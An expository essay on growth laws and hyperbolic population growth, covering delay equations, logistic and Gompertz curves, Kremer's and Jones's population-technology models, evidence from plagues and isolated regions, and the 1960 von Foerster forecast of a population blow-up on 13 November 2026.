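The test depends on the growth rate at every size up to infinity, which no data set can cover. Suppose that the rate is proportional to size until the quantity is a trillion times larger than today, and constant after that. The path has no blow-up date, but no measurement made before that point could distinguish it from a hyperbola. Ord concludes that a measured acceleration can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless one also assumes a functional form. A high measured exponent is good evidence about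 growth in the range of sizes where it was measured, but weak evidence about growth at sizes a thousand times larger.

The choice of measure can also change the kind of growth. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. A chess program whose rating rises linearly is becoming exponentially stronger on the basic measure, and both descriptions are correct. Similarly, the logarithm of a double exponential grows exponentially. Taking the logarithm doesn't change a blow-up date, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity on the same date.

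### Yearly steps and delays

In all these laws growth compounds continuously, so that each addition begins to raise the growth rate at once. Suppose that it comes in yearly steps instead, and that each year the quantity grows by a percentage equal to its size at the start of that year:

x(n + 1) = x(n) · (1 + 0.01·x(n)).

With a starting value of 1, this is the yearly version of the hyperbola in the table. It can't become infinite, because there are only finitely many steps before any date and each adds a finite amount. In year 100, when the continuous version blows up, the stepped version is at about 30. It reaches 415 in year 105, 48,000 in year 107, 23 million in year 108 and 5 trillion in year 109. After that, the number of digits roughly doubles every year, so the path is a double exponential.

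Ord gives a general condition for growth that comes in feedback loops. The quantity can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many loops fit in before it, so the time each loop takes, which he calls the generation time, must shrink fast enough for the times to have a finite sum. Adding one unit per loop is then enough, but otherwise no amount of growth per loop is. Ord takes an example from Solomonoff (1985), in which AI researchers run on the computers that they improve. Each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next, as on a hyperbola, so if the first doubling takes two years, the speed becomes infinite after four.

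He thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can shrink towards zero. New chip-making technology takes decades, and a better method of pretraining, the first long stage of training a model, takes months. If the generation time reaches a floor while each loop still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into an exponential that is faster than the original one. On this view, a feedback loop normally produces superexponential growth without a blow-up date, which is impossible under the power law. This is a convincing argument against growth to infinity, but a much weaker reason to lower forecasts of large finite growth. In the yearly example, the steps delay reaching a size of 23 million by only about eight years.

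A delay has a similar effect. Suppose that the growth rate is proportional to the size at some earlier time:

g(t) = a·x(t − τ),

where τ is a fixed number of years. During the first τ years, the sizes that determine the growth rate all lie in the past, so they are known and finite. The growth rate over that period is then an ordinary function of time with a ceiling, and the size at the end of it is finite. The same argument now covers the next τ years, and so on for ever. Mathematicians call this the method of steps, and *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) uses it both to prove that solutions exist and to calculate them.

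The resulting path stays finite but still rises very steeply. Suppose a quantity follows the hyperbola up to year 0, and from then on its growth rate depends on its size 25 years earlier, starting again at 1%. The quantity reaches 6.6 in year 100, 27 in year 125 and about 1,600 in year 150. By year 175 it has more than thirty digits.

Growth that depends on past sizes can still reach infinity in finite time. Ichida's *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) replaces the single past date with a memory of all past sizes that fades exponentially. The absolute rate of increase is this memory raised to a power p. For any p above 1, the quantity still blows up, however quickly or slowly the memory fades. With p = 2, it grows as one over the cube of the time left, compared with one over the time left in the law without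 memory. This growth path matches a power law with a scale exponent of 1/3 instead of 1. Ichida's *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) uses Osgood's test to extend the result to a wider class of laws.

A fading memory weights the recent past most heavily, so some of the feedback is immediate, whereas a fixed delay postpones all of it. A minimum lag is more realistic for human populations, since newborns cannot yet have children or contribute ideas.

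A delay can also have the opposite effect, allowing a blow-up by postponing the slowing of growth. *Unbounded and blow-up solutions for a delay logistic equation with positive feedback* (Győri, Nakata and Röst, 2017) studies a population whose growth rate may rise or fall with its present size but always falls with its size one unit of time earlier. The paper proves that some starting histories lead to a blow-up if, and only if, the rate rises with present size. The proof constructs a population that was small until recently and is now very large. Because the slowing effect still depends on the small past size, the population follows a hyperbola to infinity before its recent growth can slow it. This can happen even when the population has a stable equilibrium, to which it would return after a small disturbance.

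### Rates that fall with size

The power law g = s·x^B also covers growth that slows as the quantity gets larger. The derivation with x^(−B) holds for negative B as well, and if b stands for −B, the path is

x(t) = (x(0)^b + b·s·t)^(1/b).

This is power-law growth, in which the size eventually rises as a fixed power of time. With b = 1 growth is linear, and with b = 1/2 the size grows as the square of time. The growth rate falls towards zero, but the size still grows without limit.

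A ceiling requires a rate that reaches zero at a finite size. The simplest such law is the logistic, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst introduced in 1838. Its growth rate falls in a straight line from r, when the size is negligible, to zero at a size K, the carrying capacity:

g = r·(1 − x/K).

The reciprocal solves this law as it solved the hyperbola. With y = 1/x, dy/dt = −g·y = −r·(y − 1/K). The gap between the reciprocal and 1/K therefore shrinks exponentially, and turning the result upside down gives

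x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x(0) − 1)·e^(−rt)).

The absolute increase is largest at half the ceiling, where the S-shaped curve has its inflection point. The growth rate falls from the start, so a logistic curve is never superexponential.

Nielsen treats the logistic and the hyperbola as cases of one law, g = a₀ + a₁x, with a₀ positive. The path is logistic if a₁ is negative and exponential if a₁ is zero. If a₁ is positive, the path blows up after (1/a₀)·ln(1 + a₀/(a₁·x(0))) years. If half of an initial 1% growth rate is constant and the other half is proportional to size, the blow-up comes in year 139, compared with year 100 if the whole rate is proportional to size.

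The Gompertz law also has a ceiling, but its growth rate falls with the logarithm of size:

g = r·ln(K/x).

With u = ln(K/x), this becomes du/dt = −r·u, so u shrinks exponentially and

x(t) = K · exp(−ln(K/x(0))·e^(−rt)).

The growth rate is r·u, so it also falls exponentially with time. The Gompertz law is therefore the double exponential with a negative c. Its turning point is at K/e, about 37% of the ceiling. It has no early phase of steady exponential growth, because the growth rate is higher when the quantity is smaller.

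Tumour studies often use the Gompertz law. Laird (1965), in *Dynamics of Tumour Growth*, described the growth of mouse, rat and rabbit tumours as an exponential process "limited by an exponential retardation", in which cells take longer and longer to divide. More recently, *Gompertz growth with a shared carrying capacity* fitted single tumours in ten mice with an error of 0.034 for the Gompertz law and 0.044 for the logistic. *Population modeling of tumor growth curves and the reduced Gompertz model* also ranks the Gompertz law above the logistic and the exponential.

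In the next table, each law starts at size 1 with a growth rate of 1% a year. The logistic and Gompertz laws have a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Constant rate | B = −0.5 | B = −1 (linear growth) | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.52 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 7.39 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 5.06 | 3.81 |
| 400 | 54.6 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 9.04 | 6.67 |

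The Gompertz curve and the power law with B = −0.5 stay within half a per cent of each other for the first century, even though the Gompertz curve has a ceiling of 10 and the power law has no ceiling.

### Why an early logistic looks exponential

While the size x is small compared with the ceiling K, the term x/K in the logistic growth rate is close to zero, so the rate is close to r and the curve stays near the exponential with the same r and the same starting size. Rearranging the logistic solution shows that the curve falls short of this exponential by a fraction of the exponential's value that never exceeds x/K, the share of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached.

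Suppose two quantities grow logistically from 1 with r equal to 10% a year, one with a ceiling of a thousand and the other with a ceiling of a million. An exponential with the same starting size and r reaches 10 after 23 years, when the first quantity is 0.9% below it and the second 0.0009% below. Up to that point, measurements accurate only to within 1% could not distinguish the two curves from each other or from the exponential. A good exponential fit is therefore no evidence against a ceiling far above the data.

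Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) why it is hard to estimate the ceiling of an S-shaped curve from early data. Such a curve combines a growth term with a damping term, and early data carry information almost only about the growth term. Three perfect measurements would fix the three parameters of a logistic curve, but only if one already knew the curve was logistic. They construct other S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling. For these, even infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential part would leave the ceiling unknown.

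In practice, noise and the assumption of a ceiling tend to make forecasts put the turning point too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves to it as it progressed. Until the real turning point arrived, the fitted one stayed close to the date of the forecast. They find the same bias in published forecasts. In July 2020, for example, a peer-reviewed paper used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million covid-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases.

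Murphy, Jaafari and Dobrovolny (2016), in *Differences in predictions of ODE models of tumor growth*, tested seven growth laws on a human tumour that other researchers had grown in mice and measured 14 times over 114 days. They fitted each law to the first seven measurements and compared its forecast with the rest. All seven fitted the early data reasonably well, but their forecasts diverged. The logistic and Gompertz laws both gave a maximum volume of about 2,000 cubic millimetres when fitted to the early data, but about 7,000 and 5,000 respectively when fitted to all 14 measurements. Every law except the exponential underestimated the later growth. The best forecast came from a law in which only cells near the tumour's surface divide, although that law neither fitted the early data most closely nor scored best on a standard statistical criterion. A single tumour can't rank the laws in general,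 but it shows that a good early fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

### Rates that rise and then fall

A growth rate can rise with size at first and fall later. The simplest law of this kind multiplies the hyperbolic rate by the logistic brake:

g = a·x·(1 − x/K).

The growth rate peaks at half the ceiling, where it equals a·K/4, and the absolute increase peaks at two thirds of the ceiling. Integrating dx/(x·g(x)) gives the time needed to reach any size x:

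a·t = 1/x(0) − 1/x + (1/K)·ln( x·(K − x(0)) / (x(0)·(K − x)) ).

The first two terms are the hyperbola, and the logarithm is the extra time that the brake adds. If the quantity starts at size 1, initially grows at 1% a year, and has a ceiling of 100, it reaches 2 in year 50.2 and 10 in year 91.5, compared with years 50 and 90 on the pure hyperbola. It reaches 50 in year 101.6, when it is growing at 25% a year, and 99 five and a half years later. A hyperbola fitted to the first ninety years would describe them well and give almost the right date for the end of the acceleration, but it would not show the size at which growth stops.

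World population has followed a path of roughly this shape, with a sharper peak. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2025), in *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, plot its growth rate against its size and find two nearly straight lines, one rising from about the year 700 to 1968 and the other falling from 1968 to 2023. The logistic law requires a falling straight line, but they find that a single logistic curve doesn't reproduce the population's path.

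## Why a growth rate might depend on size, and how to tell

Crowding slows growth in most animal populations, because larger numbers compete for the same food and space, but human growth rates rose with population until the 1960s. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) offered an early explanation in *Doomsday*. They accepted that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles, but argued that people can communicate and form coalitions, until in the limit humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. Larger coalitions are better at removing hazards and improving living conditions, they argued. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises as a power of the population, and estimated that power to be close to 1.

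The argument gives a reason for the growth rate to rise with population, but not for it to rise in proportion. Doubling the number of cooperating people might raise the growth rate by only a tenth. Kremer derives the proportionality in *Population Growth and Technological Change* from assumptions about farming, births and invention.

### Kremer's model

The model starts with production. Output Y depends on the level of technology A, the number of people x, and a fixed amount of land, which drops out of the formula if we measure it in units that make it equal to 1:

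Y = A·x^(1−α).

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of land in production. Because land is fixed, doubling the number of people less than doubles output, and income per head, y = Y/x, falls as the population rises:

y = A·x^(−α).

The next assumption comes from Malthus. Population rises when income per head is above some level m, and falls when it is below. Kremer calls m the steady-state income. It need not be the edge of starvation, and it can differ between countries. In the simplest version population adjusts at once, so income always equals m. Setting A·x^(−α) equal to m gives

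x = (A/m)^(1/α).

Technology alone now determines population. If α is a third, which Kremer regards as on the high side, doubling technology multiplies the population by eight. Output also rises by a factor of 2 · 8^(2/3) = 8, so output per person does not change.

The last assumption concerns ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something in a given year, however many other people there are, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Economists call such goods nonrival. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares computers with software. A million workers need a million computers, but one spreadsheet program serves them all. If each invention improves technology by a given percentage, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors:

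(dA/dt)/A = h·x,

where h is the research productivity of one person.

It remains to combine the pieces. Taking logarithms of the population formula gives ln x = (ln A − ln m)/α, and differentiating shows that population grows 1/α times as fast as technology. Therefore

g = (h/α)·x.

This is the hyperbolic law, with a = h/α. A larger population makes more inventions, each invention lets the land feed more people, and those people make more inventions.

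A larger population improves technology faster only if people share ideas. Suppose that each invention could help only a hundred people. A population twice as large would make twice as many inventions but would also need twice as many for the same improvement. Technology would then grow at the same rate whatever the population's size, and the population would grow exponentially.

Because ideas cross borders, the law applies to the whole area over which they spread. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from at least as many inventors. The model therefore doesn't predict that countries with more people grow faster.

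Some populous countries are poor and have produced little research, so Kremer lets research productivity rise with income. At a given level of technology, extra people could then reduce invention by making everyone poorer. With a land weight of a third, this happens only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. The effect disappears over long periods, because population in the model grows only after technology has made room for it. Income therefore stays at m, and each person's research productivity stays constant.

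Malthus's assumption is the weaker part of the model as a description of history. Ashraf and Galor (2011) point out that Kremer takes the effect of technology on population as given and doesn't test whether income per head stayed constant. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) directly estimates how population responded to income in England, using wages and population from 1250 onwards. The response was slow. Doubling real incomes added only three to six percentage points to population growth per decade, so wages could stay far from their long-run level for centuries.

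A slow response of population to income matters less when technology also advances slowly. If technology advances by 0.5% a decade and α is a third, population must grow by 1.5% a decade to keep up. On the English estimates, this requires incomes only about 20% to 40% above m, the level at which population stands still, so population would still follow technology.

### When ideas get harder to find

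The proportionality between invention and population also depends on each idea being as easy to find as the last. Jones's models drop this assumption. In the notation above,

(dA/dt)/A = h·x/A^β,

where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0 this is Kremer's simple equation. With β = 1 each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage.

Under Malthus's assumption, A is proportional to x^α, so A^β is proportional to x^(αβ). The population growth rate is then proportional to x^(1−αβ). This is the power law with scale exponent

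B = 1 − αβ.

Kremer works out the case β = 1. The exponent is then about 0.67 with a land weight of a third, and 0.9 with a land weight of a tenth, the value he uses when capital also enters production. In both cases growth still accelerates and has a blow-up date, although for the same current growth rate the date is later than with an exponent of 1.

In the modern economy, β is probably much higher. If technology grows at a steady rate, x/A^β must be constant, so research effort has to grow β times as fast as technology. Jones reports that US productivity growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s while research effort has grown enormously, and estimates that β is about 3. For computer chips, β is about 0.2. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

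With β at 3 and a land weight of a third, B is zero, so the feedback between people and ideas would produce only exponential growth. With a land weight of a tenth, B is 0.7. An estimate from modern laboratories may not apply to early inventions such as the plough, but the calculation shows that shared ideas don't guarantee a blow-up date. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes a race between technical progress and the diminishing returns that fixed land imposes. He also allows for duplicated research, so that invention rises as x^λ and B becomes λ − αβ. If B is zero or less, technology and population still grow forever, but income per head never takes off. Jones's simulations use λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, which gives B of about 0.58 with a land weight of a third.

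### How falling fertility broke the loop

The simple model can't explain why population growth slowed after the 1960s while incomes rose. In Kremer's fuller version, population growth is negative at very low incomes, rises as people escape hunger and disease, and then falls as people become rich.

To keep up with technology, population has to grow at the rate h·x/α, which rises as the population does. Faster population growth requires higher incomes, so income per head rises slowly. Eventually the required rate exceeds the highest rate that any income can produce. From then on population can't keep up with technology, income rises faster, and the higher incomes bring fertility down.

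Jones's 1999 model explains the peak. At low wages, a rise in pay makes subsistence easier to afford and leaves more for raising children. At high wages, an hour spent on a child costs more in lost earnings, so parents choose fewer children. In most accounts of the transition, death rates fall first, which speeds up population growth, and birth rates fall later.

The mechanism that accelerates growth therefore also ends the acceleration, well before the blow-up date. This is an advantage over the cooperation argument, which includes nothing to stop the acceleration. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people would have to control fertility deliberately, with a control system they called a "peoplo-stat".

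Once births stop responding to output, population growth comes from outside the loop. Jones's 2021 model starts from this case, with the number of researchers growing at a fixed rate n. If z is the growth rate of technology and invention rises in proportion to the number of researchers, z is proportional to their number divided by A^β. Differentiating the logarithm gives

dz/dt = z·(n − β·z).

This is the logistic law, applied to a growth rate instead of a size. z converges to n/β whatever its starting value. Ideas are still nonrival and people still invent them, but growth settles at a constant rate because more output no longer means more people. If β is zero, z grows exponentially at the rate n, and technology follows a double exponential, which does not blow up in finite time either.

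The constant rate applies only in the long run, and the United States may not have reached it. Jones attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more schooling, better allocation of workers and a rising share of people in research. None of these improvements can continue without limit. If Jones is right, US growth could slow after a century and a half at a steady 2%.

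Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break in the loop to about 1880. He says AI systems that could replace human workers in production and research would restore the loop, because more output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Whether growth then accelerated would depend on β and on which tasks still needed people.

### One path, two laws

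Kremer's model is a reason to expect the growth rate to depend on size, but a hyperbolic record doesn't confirm that it does. A steadily rising quantity reaches each size on exactly one date, so any formula that gives its growth rate in terms of size can be rewritten in terms of the date, or the reverse, without changing the path.

For example, the hyperbola's growth rate can be written as a·x, which depends only on size, or as 1/(T − t), which depends only on the date. Von Foerster and colleagues write their law both ways, with the growth rate rising as a power of population and as almost exactly one over the time left until T. Both versions fit the path equally well because they give the same growth rate on every date.

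The same holds for any third quantity that rises along with the population, such as the stock of knowledge. Kremer constructs a rival model in which population has no effect on invention, and the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to A³. If the land weight is a third, Malthus's assumption makes population proportional to A³ as well. The growth rate of population is then still proportional to population.

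Kremer rejects this rival explanation on modern evidence. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so under this explanation its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not. The explanation could still hold if existing technology contributed more to further progress in the past than it does now, but Kremer finds this less plausible than a model in which research requires people, particularly since systematic science now plays a larger role.

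Institutions are another candidate. In Jones's 1999 simulation, the world produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as before 10,000 BC. The larger population accounts for a factor of 108, earlier discoveries for a factor of 4, and property rights that reward inventors better for a factor of 245. This suggests that h was far from constant. But Jones chose the property-rights figures to make the model reproduce the population record, without separate historical evidence on property rights, so they measure whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained.

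A hyperbola can even arise when nobody's growth rate ever changes. *Dynamics of inhomogeneous populations and global demography models* divides humanity into groups, each with its own constant growth rate. The fastest groups make up a growing share of the total, so the average rate rises. If the initial rates follow an exponential distribution with mean r, meaning that high rates are progressively rarer, the total at time t is

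x(t) = x(0) · ∫ e^(ut)·(1/r)·e^(−u/r) du = x(0)/(1 − r·t),

where the integral runs over all rates u from zero to infinity. This is a hyperbola with a blow-up date of 1/r. The paper shows that no other distribution of rates gives exactly this curve. It also needs some groups, however tiny, with rates above any limit. If no group can grow faster than 4% a year, the total can't either, and the blow-up disappears. The model is therefore more useful as a warning about inferring causes from curves than as a complete history of population.

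### What a shock would show

To tell whether a growth rate depends on size or on date, we need something that changes one without the other. A sudden loss does this, because it reduces the size at a given date.

Suppose a hyperbolically growing quantity x loses a third of its size overnight. Under the time law g = 1/(T − t), the loss doesn't affect the growth rate, so the quantity continues at two thirds of its old path and becomes infinite on the same date. Under the size law g = a·x, the growth rate also falls by a third. The time left until x becomes infinite is 1/g, so it increases by half.

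The worked example starts at size 1 with a growth rate of 1% a year and reaches size 2 in year 50. The table shows what happens if it then loses a third of its size, with growth rates in brackets.

| Year | No loss | After the loss, size law | After the loss, time law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 (2%) | 1.33 (1.33%) | 1.33 (2%) |
| 75 | 4 (4%) | 2 (2%) | 2.67 (4%) |
| 90 | 10 (10%) | 2.86 (2.86%) | 6.67 (10%) |
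| 99 | 100 (100%) | 3.85 (3.85%) | 66.7 (100%) |
| 100 | infinite | 4 (4%) | infinite |
| 125 | no value | infinite | no value |

The loss returns the quantity to the size it had in year 25. Under the size law, it then repeats the next 25 years of growth exactly and blows up 25 years later than it would have without the loss. Under the time law, it regains the size it had before the loss in less than 17 years.

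For other values of the scale exponent B, a loss of a third multiplies the growth rate by (2/3)^B. With B = 0.5, the rate falls by 18% and the time left rises by 22%. As B approaches zero, the two predictions converge, because a constant growth rate depends on neither date nor size.

The mixture of groups behaves like a time law in this test. A plague that killed a third of every group would leave the groups' proportions, and therefore the average growth rate, unchanged.

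Real epidemics kill people but leave most of their technology behind. In Kremer's model, the survivors have more land each, earn more than m, and at first multiply faster than before, whereas the size law alone predicts slower growth in a smaller population. Technology advances more slowly while the population is smaller, because there are fewer inventors.

The size of that effect depends on how fast the population recovers. In the simplest version of the model, recovery is instant and the plague causes no delay. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that an English population took more than a century to make up half of a plague loss. If a third of the people die and the shortfall halves every hundred years, the total loss equals about 48 years of invention by the whole population. Such a plague, had it struck worldwide in 1350, would have delayed the blow-up date by roughly fifty years. Under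 the bare size law, with a blow-up date of 2026, the delay would have been about 340 years.

According to *Bones, Bacteria and Break Points* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2016), the Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, and cities on average regained their former populations within two centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues show that as England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, real wages rose substantially. Wages then fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

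This round trip supports the part of the model in which fixed land makes a larger population poorer. It provides very little evidence about invention, because Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1600. A shortage of inventors can't visibly slow growth that is already indistinguishable from zero. The researchers note that the tiny positive rate Kremer's data imply for 1200 to 1500 is also within their margin of error.

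*Microbes and Markets* finds that efficiency in England rose after the plague, although the economy was smaller, and that the gain disappeared when population grew again in the sixteenth century. A model in which fewer people produce fewer ideas doesn't predict this. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* judges the plague a plausibly external shock, but also links it to the end of serfdom in western Europe. If institutions changed at the same time as population, a later change in the growth rate can't be attributed to population alone.

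In the population estimates in Kremer's appendix, Europe had 58 million people in 1200 and grew at 0.31% a year over the next century. In 1400, after the plague, it had 60 million and grew at 0.30% a year. The similar growth rates at similar sizes suggest a size law, since the time law with a blow-up in 2026 would have raised the rate by about a third in those two centuries. But a population refilling empty land after a plague would also grow quickly, and errors in medieval population figures could easily produce or hide a difference that large.

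### Regions cut off after the last ice age

Places can also differ in size on the same date. A time law that applied everywhere would give them all the same growth rate, while a size law would give the larger ones a higher rate, provided no ideas passed between them. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice sheets raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between continents. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment because it nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania until Europeans arrived after 1492.

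He assumes that the regions started with the same technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, so a region's population was proportional to its land area. Larger regions then had more inventors, so their technology and population density should have grown faster. Each region follows its own hyperbola, with the same constant a but a different starting population.

By 1500 the regions ranked in the predicted order. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians, on an island slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Kremer chose the value of a to match the Old World's density in 1500, and the hyperbolas then give the densities in the last column.

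| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Density from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model reproduces one feature of the table. Australia has more than a hundred times the land of Tasmania but a similar density, while the Old World has eleven times the land of Australia and more than 150 times its density. Under hyperbolic growth, differences in starting size have little effect on density until the largest region approaches its blow-up date, when the effect becomes very large.

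The absolute numbers fit much less well. The model's density for the Americas is less than a sixth of Kremer's estimate, which is itself at the low end of published figures. The value of a that matches the Old World is also about six times the one he gets from world population data. At that value, the Old World's population would have been growing at almost 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite around 1573. In Kremer's table, the world's population grew at about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. He suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including that the estimated starting population is too low and that sub-Saharan Africa is counted as part of the Old World. If the starting population is ten million and sub-Saharan Africa is a separate region, the model's density for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

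The ranking is better evidence than the calibration, but it covers only four regions. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the regions would rank in exactly the order of their land areas with a probability of 1 in 24, about 4%. That is the lowest figure a comparison of four ranks can give. Adding Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania whose inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them, lowers the probability to 1 in 120. Both figures assume that, without a population effect, every order is equally likely.

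That is doubtful, because the regions differed in more than size. The blog Athenarium objects that mainland Australia had no major crops or animals suitable for domestication, so even a larger starting population might not have led to farming. Jared Diamond, whose article *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* is Kremer's source on Tasmania, later explained Eurasia's lead by its land area and its common climate, which made it easy to share plants, animals and ideas. A large continent would tend to have more species worth domesticating as well as more people, and four regions are too few to separate the two effects. Kremer does consider one difference in land quality, noting that more than half of Australia is desert while most of Tasmania is not.

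Tasmania's place at the bottom is also disputed. Kremer reports that its people lost the ability to make bone tools. But according to a review of the archaeology cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, they later made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes.

More recent studies have compared the tools of many more societies. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* found that islands with small populations had simpler tools for fishing and gathering seafood at the time of early European contact. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* examined 40 small farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types and 39% of the variation in the total number of their parts, while the risk of food shortage had no detectable effect.

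Other work supports the opposite conclusion. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that the data from Tasmania and Oceania do not support the model of learning behind these studies. The paper that cites the Tasmanian review also reports an experiment in which successive groups of people built paper planes after seeing earlier designs. Flight distances improved when each participant could learn from one earlier plane, but not when they could see two or four, possibly because there was too much to remember. Such a short task is a poor model of ten thousand years of invention, but the result weakens the assumption that more potential teachers always mean faster progress.

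Even the studies that favour Kremer test only part of his model. They compare how much technology societies had at one time, not how fast it was growing. Larger regions would also be ahead if the growth rate of technology rose with the logarithm or square root of population, so the evidence from isolated regions can support the claim that population size affects growth without showing that the scale exponent is 1.

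## Fitting size against time: the population forecast for 13 November 2026

Most historical records consist of sizes and dates, so people usually look for a hyperbola by fitting a curve of size against time. The best-known attempt, published in *Science* in 1960, put the blow-up date of world population at Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gave the actual population as around 8.3 billion.

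### Two ways to straighten a hyperbola

Two graphs from the earlier sections turn a hyperbola into a straight line. The first plots 1/x against the date. It can be drawn without guessing the blow-up date T, because T is the date when the line reaches zero.

Fitting a straight line to the reciprocals of population by minimising the vertical distances to the points gives the oldest and worst data the most influence, unless the fit gives them less weight. World population was about 300 million two thousand years ago and 3 billion in 1960, so the reciprocals, in billions, are 3.3 and 0.33. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, reports that estimates for AD 1 differ from their average by about 30%, compared with 1.5% for estimates after 1850. A 30% error moves the ancient point by 1.0, which is three times the 1960 reciprocal.

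The second graph has logarithmic axes for both the size and the time left, T − t. Any power law x = K/(T − t)^k, where k = 1/B and B is the scale exponent, is a straight line on this graph, and a 10% error in size moves a point by the same distance whatever its date. But plotting any point requires choosing T first. Researchers usually choose the T that makes the points look straightest, or fit T together with the other constants, so some of the straightness comes from the choice of T.

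Changing T can straighten the graph of any power law from the hyperbola to the exponential. If T is very far in the future, ln(T − t) is almost exactly ln T − t/T, which is a linear function of the date. The graph then becomes an ordinary logarithmic plot of size against date, on which exponential growth is a straight line.

One can also nearly straighten curves that are not power laws. The double exponential in the earlier table never becomes infinite, but a power law with k = 1.68 and a blow-up in year 156 stays within 2% of it throughout its first century. A straight line on this graph shows that growth accelerated, but it is poor evidence that a blow-up date exists.

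### The 1960 forecast

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, worked with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot to test the idea that cooperation makes human growth rates rise with population. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 from sources including encyclopaedias, almanacs, a League of Nations yearbook and books by demographers. They discarded estimates that seemed to be copies of others, and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation.

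They fitted all three constants of the power law, T, K and k, by least squares, a method that minimises the sum of the squared errors, and obtained

- T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 (the blow-up date, as a year)
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009.

The scale exponent B is 1/0.990, or 1.01, so the fitted curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. The fit did not require this, since k was free to take other values. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%.

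The decimal 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, which is von Foerster's birthday and a Friday in 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the choice of day a joke that the science does not support. An error of five and a half years either way covers about 4,000 days, and the fit gives no reason to prefer one of them to its neighbours. The joke still drew attention, and MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, recalls that newspapers and magazines around the world discussed the article.

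Even the error of 5.5 years is too small for a forecast, because it accounts only for scatter in the 24 estimates. It assumes that the population follows this formula and will continue to.

As a second argument for their confidence, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, with the formula and the population figures of the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 one had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last observation. But that percentage compares about 70 years with a record of almost two thousand, and the population changes far more than the date. In the formula, it rises 28-fold between the year 0 and 1958, and then more than tenfold by 2020.

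The formula also gives odd results for the distant past. It puts the population a million years ago at about 200,000 and the first lone human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper presents these figures playfully and acknowledges that its assumption that people communicate with one another loses its meaning so far back.

The paper wrongly gives the doubling time as 0.445 times the time left. Its own equation gives a factor of 1 − 2^(−1/0.99), which is 0.503, so the doubling time in November 1960 was 33 years by that equation, not 29. The error does not affect the forecast, because the main formula doesn't use that constant.

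### How the formula did

The next table sets the formula's mid-year values beside United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | −4% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | +14% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | +263% |

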